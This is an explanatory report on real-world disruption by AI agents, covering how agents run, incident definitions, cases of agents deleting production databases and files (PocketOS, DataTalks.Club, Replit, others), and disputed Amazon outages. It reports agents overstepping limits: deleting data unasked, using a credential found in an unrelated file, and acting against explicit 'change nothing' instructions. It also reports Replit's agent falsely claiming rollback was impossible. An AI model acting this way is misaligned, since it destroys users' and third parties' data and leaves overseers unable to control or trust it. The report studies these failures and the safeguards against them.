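# Disruption caused by AI agents: documented cases, failure modes and how they are assessed

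## What AI agents do and what counts as disruption

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to fix a fault in a website will open the code, change it, run the tests, read the error messages, try again and perhaps put the new version online, all in response to one request. Some agents have deleted data, interrupted services or entered computer systems that their operators had no permission to use. Many of these cases involved no attacker and happened while the agent was doing a job for someone.

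Agents were already common by the autumn of 2026, above all in programming. On GitHub, the website where developers store and share much of the world's software, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on the same figures, puts the September number at about 110 million, roughly six times March's. A person may still read each proposal before accepting it. GitHub also sells coding agents, so it has a stake in the numbers.

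Across business as a whole, the use of agents is more uneven. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* summarises a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. At firms with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their firm was scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms, the share stayed near 22%.

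### The agent loop

Suppose the manager of a small clinic types a request to move Thursday's appointments to Friday and let the patients know. The AI model can only take in text and put out text. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, runs around the model and sends it the manager's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. One tool reads the calendar, one changes it and one sends email.

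The model's first output is a request to read Thursday's calendar. This is a tool call, a single action that an agent takes through software. The harness carries it out, adds the result (six appointments) to the history and sends the full history, including the goal, back to the model. The model's next output is a call to read Friday's calendar, which has four free slots. Four more calls move four patients into those slots, leaving two patients without one. The model might ask the manager what to do with them, or it might move them to Monday, a day nobody mentioned. It then sends six emails. When the model produces an output without a tool call, the loop stops and the manager reads a short summary.

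*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same cycle. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, whereas older automation follows steps written in advance.

That makes agents flexible, but it also lets an early mistake spread. The model's only information about the clinic is what its tools return. If the clinic has two branches and the first call opens the wrong branch's calendar, each later step can be competent and still wrong, because it relies on a result that showed no sign of error. The agent then emails six patients of the other branch about appointments that should not have been moved.

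Larger systems run many such loops at once. Some Anthropic products hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, and the company acknowledges that a user can then no longer follow the work as a single thread. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets policy standards, uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for such arrangements. In its *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the term generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide a task among themselves and pursue it over long periods with little supervision.

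### What fixes an agent's reach

The damage the clinic's agent could do depends first on its tools and only partly on how good the model is. Without the email tool, the agent could draft a message to a patient but not send it.

Agents also use credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a system. When the agent asks the calendar service to delete an entry, the service checks that the token is valid and covers deletion, but not whether the manager would have wanted the deletion. So if the manager's account can wipe the entire calendar, an agent running on that account can too, even though it only needs to move six appointments.

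An agent's surroundings also limit what it can disrupt, since it can only affect systems it can contact. Anthropic gives the example that the same agent has access to different data, and carries different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

The last element is the approval point, where the software waits for a person to say yes. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The clinic manager might let the agent read the calendar without asking but check every email before it goes out. This works well for short tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges that when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated prompts become a nuisance and some users stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start.

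If the harness blocks every delete call, the agent cannot delete anything through that tool. A standing instruction in the prompt, such as "do not delete anything", is weaker because it is only text in the model's input, and the model can still produce a delete call.

### Autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next. This depends mostly on how the agent is set up. The clinic's agent has little autonomy if the manager approves every call and a great deal if the manager reads only the summary, even though the model is the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this central to their analysis of 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They argue that whether a person can notice, halt or reverse a failure depends largely on the set-up someone chose for the agent, and not just on the model.

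Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on how much autonomy people grant agents, covering late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching, but they stepped in when something looked wrong instead of checking each action beforehand. Most stretches of unattended work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

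Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is fairly reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. Human involvement appeared less common on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. All these figures need some caution because Claude did the classifying, Anthropic could not see all of its customers' systems, and the data come from one company and predate most of the growth of 2026.

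### Why a wrong action is worse than a wrong answer

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. The case comes from ordinary use and rests on the journalist's account. The exchange was unpleasant, but, as Wang and colleagues observe, he could close the window. A chatbot's text can affect the world only through a person who reads it.

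The harness carries out a tool call as soon as the model produces it, and a person reads about it afterwards, if at all. If the clinic manager had asked a chatbot for a new timetable, the manager would have noticed the strange names and thrown the list out. The agent made the same error and emailed six people. The manager can easily move a calendar entry back but cannot unsend an email, and a second email does not undo the inconvenience to a patient who has already rearranged a day off work.

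Chat can also cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 36 of them, a person acted on what an AI system had produced, and real harm followed in 31 of those cases. The person missed a chance to stop the error, but when an agent runs without approval points, no one has that chance.

### Three levels of disruption

A failed agent can affect the user, infrastructure or a wider system, and these levels differ in who is harmed and who can fix the problem.

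Disruption at the user level means that the person or organisation running the agent loses data, money or working time. In July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company founder's production database (the live one that the business depended on) during ordinary use, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

Disruption at the level of infrastructure slows or stops a service that other people rely on. Wang and colleagues attribute a roughly thirteen-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in mainland China to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which was also in ordinary use, though the agent's share in causing the outage is disputed. The people cut off from the service were third parties who neither ran nor used the agent, and they could not have approved or stopped its actions.

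Disruption at the level of the wider system spreads between organisations or arises from many agents behaving alike, so no single operator can end it by switching off one agent. In a hypothetical case, many trading agents built on the same model sell the same asset within the same minute.

The levels describe how far an effect spreads and give little indication of its severity. Losing a database can put a small company out of business, while a slow website may delay a million people by ten seconds each. An event can also move up the levels, for example if the deleted database belongs to a payment service that a few hundred shops depend on.

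### Incident, hazard, realised harm

Governments have worked together on definitions of the two basic terms. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets them out for the OECD, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the same wording.

An AI incident, on this definition, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

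- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, so near misses count as hazards. For example, the clinic's agent might move the wrong patients. This is an incident if one of them misses an urgent treatment and falls ill, but a hazard if the manager notices in time and telephones everybody.

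The definition is broad, and Perset and Aranda broaden it further in their notes. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property, so a deleted database that costs a firm money is an incident even if nobody is physically hurt. An outage can qualify in the same way even if the service is not critical infrastructure. Failures that arise from interactions between two or more agents also count, and a run of small incidents can add up to a serious one. The most severe category is the "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Because the definition covers harm caused "directly or indirectly", an event can qualify even if the agent was not the sole or main cause of the harm.

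Realised harm is a consequence that a real person or organisation has suffered, rather than one shown only to be possible. Kumar and colleagues apply this distinction strictly. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data to an outsider. The product was live and the weakness was real, but no harm to customers was documented, so the registry lists the event as demonstrated rather than realised. The OECD would call it a hazard. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm because data was lost.

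The two cases also differ in whether an attacker was involved. The Copilot demonstration needed somebody to write a hostile email, while the Replit deletion was a no-adversary failure, meaning one that no attacker triggered. Either kind could happen at the clinic. A thief might hide instructions in an email so that the agent forwards medical records to him, a trick known as prompt injection. Or the agent might send the records to the wrong one of two patients called Martin. The leak is much the same in both cases, but a filter that catches hostile text would not prevent the mix-up between patients. Kumar and colleagues count 92 no-adversary failures among their 487 records, 87 of them with realised harm. That high proportion reflects which failures reach public notice, not how often agents fail.

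### When a test harms an outsider

Developers test agents before release, and these tests may use a working internet connection or a live account. An agent under test might flood a stranger's server with requests or log in to it with a password it found. The developer may record this as a test that went wrong, but the server's owner faces the same outage or break-in as if a customer had been running the agent, and never agreed to take part in the test.

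The OECD definition covers this situation because it includes the development of an AI system as well as its use. Perset and Aranda state that development can cause harm before a system is widely deployed, although their example, training a model on copyrighted material, is much milder. Kumar and colleagues address the point more directly, stating that a controlled test on a live system can still have a real consequence for a third party. This seems to be uncommon among the events that become public. Their registry holds 285 records of research demonstrations and of weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly, and only five of these involved realised harm.

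The setting in which an agent ran (ordinary use, a test or training run, or a simulation) does not determine whether anyone was harmed, so each case has to be assessed for both setting and harm. The exception is a pure simulation. If the server, its owner and its data are all invented, an agent that destroys them harms nobody, and the result is at most evidence of a hazard.

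## Deletion of data that nobody asked the agent to delete

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no attacker was involved.

Deletions of this kind tend to follow a chain:

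1. The agent runs into an obstacle, or receives an instruction that leaves room for interpretation.
2. It acts on a wrong assumption about what a command will affect.
3. It holds, or finds, a credential that permits the command.
4. The system carries out the deletion at once, so nobody can cancel it.
5. The backups disappear along with the original.

The obstacle and the wrong assumption concern the model, while the credential, the instant deletion and the backups are ordinary system administration issues that would be just as dangerous if a tired employee were doing the work.

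### PocketOS

Most of what is public about what the agent did comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted on X the next day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date. Crane was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. He stresses that it was the flagship because he expected people to tell him he should have paid for a better model.

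The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it found that a key or password did not match what the system expected. A developer would probably have corrected it or asked a colleague for the right one. The agent instead set out to delete a volume, the unit of storage in which PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, keeps a customer's data. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the production database.

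The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched the files on the machine and found a Railway token in one unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give a service commands. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

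The volume's backups were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the newer data. PocketOS was not completely offline for all of that time. By the time Crane wrote, he had put the old copy online, so his customers had a working system without the last three months of data.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to pick up cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

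The data came back on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane says the data was back within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, finding out, and Cooper confirms this. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane's original post, which had over 6.8 million views within days, described the loss as permanent, but it turned out to be temporary. The disruption on Saturday still caused actual harm, some of it to rental firms and drivers who had never used the agent.

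Three days after Crane's post, Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Abdelwahab explains that when a customer deletes a volume through Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours before removing the data, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay.

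Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane claims that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens and Crane's had the widest scope available, though he concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, because the narrower tokens he lists restrict their holder to a workspace, a project or an environment, and he mentions no ordinary token that allows changes to web addresses but forbids deletion. If none exists, a token for the production environment could still have deleted the production volume, which is much of what Crane was complaining about.

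They also differ on the backups. Crane points to a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway did restore the data, so copies existed, but for two days Crane could not see or use them.

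Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time Railway had published its account. According to Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might alter or destroy a production environment. The reason they did not stop this command is unexplained. The customer and the host both confirm that the deletion happened during ordinary use, but the details of what happened inside Cursor depend on Crane's account.

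### Other deletions

DataTalks.Club is an online community that runs data courses. Its owner, Alexey Grigorev, was watching the agent but did not stop the deletion. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published on his newsletter alexeyondata, gives a full timeline. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He managed both projects with Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists everything it has built in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated the infrastructure as if it did not exist and started to build it all again.

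Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and asked it to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform files so that the agent could compare the two sets. When the agent unpacked them, the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting items individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, its automatic snapshots, the network and the servers.

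The data was lost because an old file that had been missing came back just before the agent ran a command that deletes everything the file lists. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but the missing file had produced only duplicates.

Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. It contained two and a half years of coursework, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The case comes from ordinary use and is based on Grigorev's own description, in which he blames himself. Claude had recommended keeping the two projects separate, and he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

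In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Unusually, the agent then told the founder using it, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state (Fortune, 2025). This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly and announced new safeguards, so the company does not dispute that the deletion happened.

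In autumn 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and had found one wrong page reference that it had not yet corrected. NDTV reports that Baude restored everything from Dropbox's version history. This case is hard to place on the chain because nobody has explained how checking page numbers led to a deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* distinguishes it from PocketOS because the PocketOS agent deleted something to get past a problem, while Baude's apparently made a mistake. The same article mentions an agent that reportedly deleted the edit of an entire television show weeks before its release.

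Two further cases are less well documented because the evidence comes from users' own posts. In late 2025, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity reported that its agent had wiped a whole drive partition after he asked it only to clear a project's temporary files. In early 2026, a user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work on a personal computer, reported that it had deleted years of family photographs while tidying a desktop.

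All six cases come from ordinary use.

| Case | Trigger | What permitted the deletion | Reversible when it ran? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Credential mismatch in the staging environment | A token for the whole account, found in an unrelated file | Not by the customer | Railway restored the data two days later |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Removal of duplicate resources, with the wrong state file in place | The owner's rights over all his infrastructure | Not by the customer | Amazon restored the database after about 24 hours |
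| Replit, July 2025 | Unclear; the agent was working during a code freeze | Direct access to the production database | Yes, although the agent reported otherwise | The founder recovered the data by hand |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Request to clear temporary files | The user's own rights over the drive | No; the command bypassed the recycle bin | Incomplete, by the user's account |
| Claude Cowork, early 2026 | Request to tidy a desktop | Access to the user's folders | Yes, because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for a time | The user restored the photographs from iCloud |
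| Baude, autumn 2026 | Request to update page numbers | Access to the folder of notes | Yes, through Dropbox | Baude restored all the files |

The data was recovered in five of the six cases, but luck played a large part. Neither Crane nor Grigorev knew that the copy used to restore his data existed, and both had to rely on a company's staff to find it. These six cases are the ones that attracted attention, so they don't show how often deleted data can be recovered in general.

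### Why an instruction is not a technical barrier

Crane had already given the kind of firm instruction that people often suggest in response to these stories. His project contained explicit safety rules, and Cursor adds its own rules to the text that the model receives.

As with the clinic's agent, these rules are only text in the model's input, so they can make a forbidden command much less likely but not impossible. By contrast, an ordinary program on the server enforces permissions, regardless of how a request came about or how the model justified it.

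In the PocketOS case, the rules were in the model's input, but they never reached Railway. Railway's server received a valid token and a request to delete a volume, and it processed the request as it would have processed one from the customer's own scripts.

The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. Any developer would understand that the rule's purpose does, and perhaps a model usually would too, but nobody can list every destructive action in advance.

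Even if Crane had written a better rule, such as "never delete production data", it might not have prevented the deletion. If the model was treating the volume as part of staging, it would not have applied the rule. A better rule might not have helped at DataTalks.Club either, because Grigorev had asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and both he and the agent proceeded as though the destroy command would do that.

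Even unambiguous instructions can fail. Replit's agent made changes after Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. Something similar happened to an inbox that the agent OpenClaw was clearing. In the Cursor case, an employee of the company publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Enforced limits can therefore fail too, but an engineer can find and fix such a bug, whereas no one can confirm by inspecting an instruction that a model will always follow it.

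Enforced permissions have a different weakness: they have to cover everything the agent can get hold of. Crane never gave the agent the token, but the agent could get it from a file on a machine where it could run commands. Blocking a tool named "delete volume" would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a general-purpose command that can send any request to any server. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev argues that limiting access matters more than blocking every dangerous command. This seems right, because there are many ways to delete a database but usually only a few credentials that allow it.

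### What a confession is worth

Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed its failings at length: it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and it did much to make the story famous. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account depends heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable.

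The model generates such a reply from the conversation so far, which by then includes the command, its result and the user's question. It has no log of the computation that led to the command, so it cannot look up the reason. It can only construct an explanation that fits the transcript, much as an outsider could. The question also affects the answer. An angry customer who asks why the agent broke its rules is already assuming that it did, and developers train these models to be agreeable, so the model may accept the accusation.

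Logs can show which command the agent sent, where it found the token and what rules were in the prompt, and they are better evidence of these facts than the agent's confession. People are most interested in the agent's explanation of why it acted, which logs cannot settle. "I guessed" is consistent with what happened at PocketOS, but the model may instead have mixed up two identifiers, or the difference between staging and production may have played no part in its output. These explanations would call for different fixes, and the confession cannot be used to tell which is right.

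Other cases also give reason for caution about agents' accounts of their own actions. Replit's agent reasonably described its action as a "catastrophic failure" but wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back. Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made this up or lacked the information. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through "my own carelessness". Carelessness in a person would mean that their attention was elsewhere, but a model's use of the word is an apology and does not identify a cause.

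An agent's explanations can still be useful. When Grigorev asked why Terraform was creating so many resources, the agent answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. This was correct, and he could check it against the missing state file. The answer was about the state of a program, which the agent could examine, rather than the origin of the agent's own output. A confession is best treated as a lead to investigate.

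Better evidence would include the full record of what the model received and produced before the deletion, and the host's log of requests. An investigator could also recreate the situation with dummy data and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. If the agent deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs, but in only 2 of 100 when the volume's name included "production", that would be much stronger evidence about the cause than any apology. Neither Crane nor Railway reports having tried this.

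### Which remedies would have worked

If the only token on Crane's machine had been limited to the staging environment, Railway's server would have rejected a request to delete a production volume, whatever the agent assumed. Abdelwahab also promotes a newer connection for agents that lets the user choose which projects an agent can access and leaves no long-lived token on the disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still misuse the tools it has.

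The main drawback of narrow credentials is the work of creating a token for each purpose, keeping track of them all and dealing with the errors when one is too narrow. People in a hurry choose a broad token instead, as Crane apparently did without realising it. Grigorev's equivalent safeguard would have been to keep his two projects apart, but combining them saved him $5 to $10 a month. He is now considering separate Amazon accounts for development and production.

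This remedy is less useful for an agent like Baude's. An agent that edits documents needs write access to them, and on most personal computers permission to change a file in a folder comes with permission to delete it. The practical substitute is to give the agent a copy of the folder, but the user then has to check the result and move the changes back.

Delayed deletion protects data even when a credential grants too much access. Railway's version, which Abdelwahab had described in an earlier post, marks a volume with a future deletion time instead of removing the data immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API and added a delay for backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with the delay in place he could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon. Dropbox and iCloud similarly let Baude and the Cowork user recover deleted files.

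The delay limits the damage, but a service may still stop working as soon as its database is marked for deletion, and the data is lost if nobody notices before the delay ends. Storage also costs a little more, and data that someone urgently wants destroyed, such as leaked medical records, remains for two more days. Immediate deletion was useful for some customers' automated scripts, which is presumably one reason the old API route lasted so long.

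A major reason for a delay is that agents can delete files very quickly. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 files a second. At that rate, even somebody watching the screen would have lost thousands of files before reacting.

A separate backup helps when other safeguards fail, provided that the command that deletes the original cannot also delete the backup. Grigorev thought he had such a backup, but he lost his snapshots along with the database. He now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. At around 3 a.m. every night, an automated job also builds a working database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that the backup is usable. The job takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the database is then switched off so that he pays only for storage.

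Even a good backup lacks any data entered after it was made. A copy made at 2 a.m. is 21 hours old by 11 p.m., when Grigorev lost his database. A course platform may lose one day's homework this way, while a car rental firm would lose a day of bookings, including some for the next morning.

The first remedy on Crane's list is to require confirmation outside the model for destructive requests, so that the agent cannot complete the approval by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. Typing the name would not meet his test, because an agent that can write a deletion command can also write a name. A message to the owner's phone would meet it, as long as the agent cannot read messages on that phone.

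How well a confirmation request works depends on what it contains. Grigorev was in effect asked for confirmation, since the agent announced the destroy command before running it. He let it proceed because he and the agent were making the same mistake about what it would delete. An hour earlier, he had caught the first mistake as soon as he saw a long list of resources that should not have been there. He would probably have approved a request to delete "duplicate resources", but probably not one that listed the course database. Confirmation requests take time and attention, and Anthropic found with its own products that people who receive too many stop reading them, so it makes sense to keep them for the few actions that cannot be undone.

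A software company can also remove the dangerous command altogether. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of Prisma, a widely used database tool, has no reset command for an agent to run. Madden is promoting his company's product, but the idea is sound, if limited. Developers who used the command safely lose it, and an agent with a broad credential can still delete the database by other means. Grigorev acknowledges that the deletion protection he has since turned on is similarly limited, because anyone with sufficient rights can turn it off from the command line.

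Grigorev's most drastic change was to stop letting the agent run Terraform commands. It still generates a plan, but he reads the plan and types every command himself. This would have prevented his accident and probably most of the others, but it also removes much of the reason for using an agent. Someone with hundreds of routine changes to make is unlikely to keep it up for long.

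## Service outages, and how to tell whether an agent caused them

When an agent changes a system that many organisations rely on, it can cut off people who have never heard of the agent or the company running it. Outages are harder to attribute than deletions such as the one at PocketOS, because large services often fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and many people and programs change them every day.

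### How one change becomes an outage

Suppose an engineer at a cloud company asks an agent to fix a fault in a billing service. The agent runs on the engineer's account and has all of the engineer's permissions. A second engineer might spot a bad change, but only if the company's software makes the agent wait for that review. Otherwise, the change goes straight to production and affects customers at once. Other services that fetch data from the billing service then start to fail, although nobody has changed them.

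Restoring a service usually takes much longer than breaking it. An agent can delete a group of servers with one command, but engineers then have to find out what happened, rebuild the servers in the right order, restore the settings and data, and check that everything works.

None of these steps requires AI. In October 2025, an outage of about 15 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's (Bloomberg, *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours*, 2025). Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). This outage was far more serious than the one two months later that made headlines because of an agent.

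### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in a region in mainland China. The outage became widely known in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it and Amazon published a rebuttal.

GeekWire reports both accounts. The newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that the service ran on. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

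Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, was misconfigured, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says that the outage hit one service in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

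The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. GeekWire points out that the original article already included Amazon's "user error" defence. Amazon's rebuttal does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. The rebuttal also gives no duration, although a spokesperson told Reuters that the event was "brief", as The Standard reports. Thirteen hours is not brief, but losing a spending dashboard is much less serious than losing the servers that run a business.

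The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of the company.

Neither account is easy to check. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, while Amazon sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a goal of 80% weekly use. The outage is confirmed and happened during ordinary use, but the agent's responsibility for it is disputed. The OECD's incident monitor goes further than this evidence allows. The machine-generated summary in its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* attributes the harm directly to a malfunction of Kiro and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed them. The OECD says the monitor does not represent its official views.

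### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

AI can contribute to an outage without an agent changing anything. It can write code that a person puts into the live system, or give advice that a person follows. In both cases, the person making the change has a chance to catch the mistake.

Human review before deployment can be valuable. In Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit describes AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down a production database had it been deployed. But an anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. Requiring a person to approve code offers little protection if nobody reads it.

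Amazon's shop had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The best public detail on two of them comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarises. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents list Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the triggers.

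On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than fifty times as many as in the other outage. The documents trace the 5 March outage to a change that somebody put into production without following the formal documentation and approval process. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time. These reports do not connect the outage to an AI tool.

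The suspicion that AI played a larger part comes from another internal document, prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have been hiding something embarrassing, or someone may have checked the claim and found it didn't hold up. Roytburg also reports that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shop's infrastructure, acknowledged in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

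Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say when it happened, though 2 March seems the most likely date. It also says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let an engineer's error spread too far. This is hard to reconcile with its own description, because the tool's advice contributed to the incident, along with the outdated wiki page and the engineer's trust.

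Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. However, NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" under which two people must review each change to about 335 of Amazon's most important systems. Both can be true if the requirement applies to everyone, with or without AI. The retail outages are confirmed and happened in ordinary use, but the only AI contribution Amazon acknowledges is bad advice to a person. The outages are therefore weak evidence about what happens when agents change live systems themselves.

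### Two warnings against hasty attribution

Even the basic cause of the television season's deletion, mentioned earlier, remains unclear. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and the agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* relays the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

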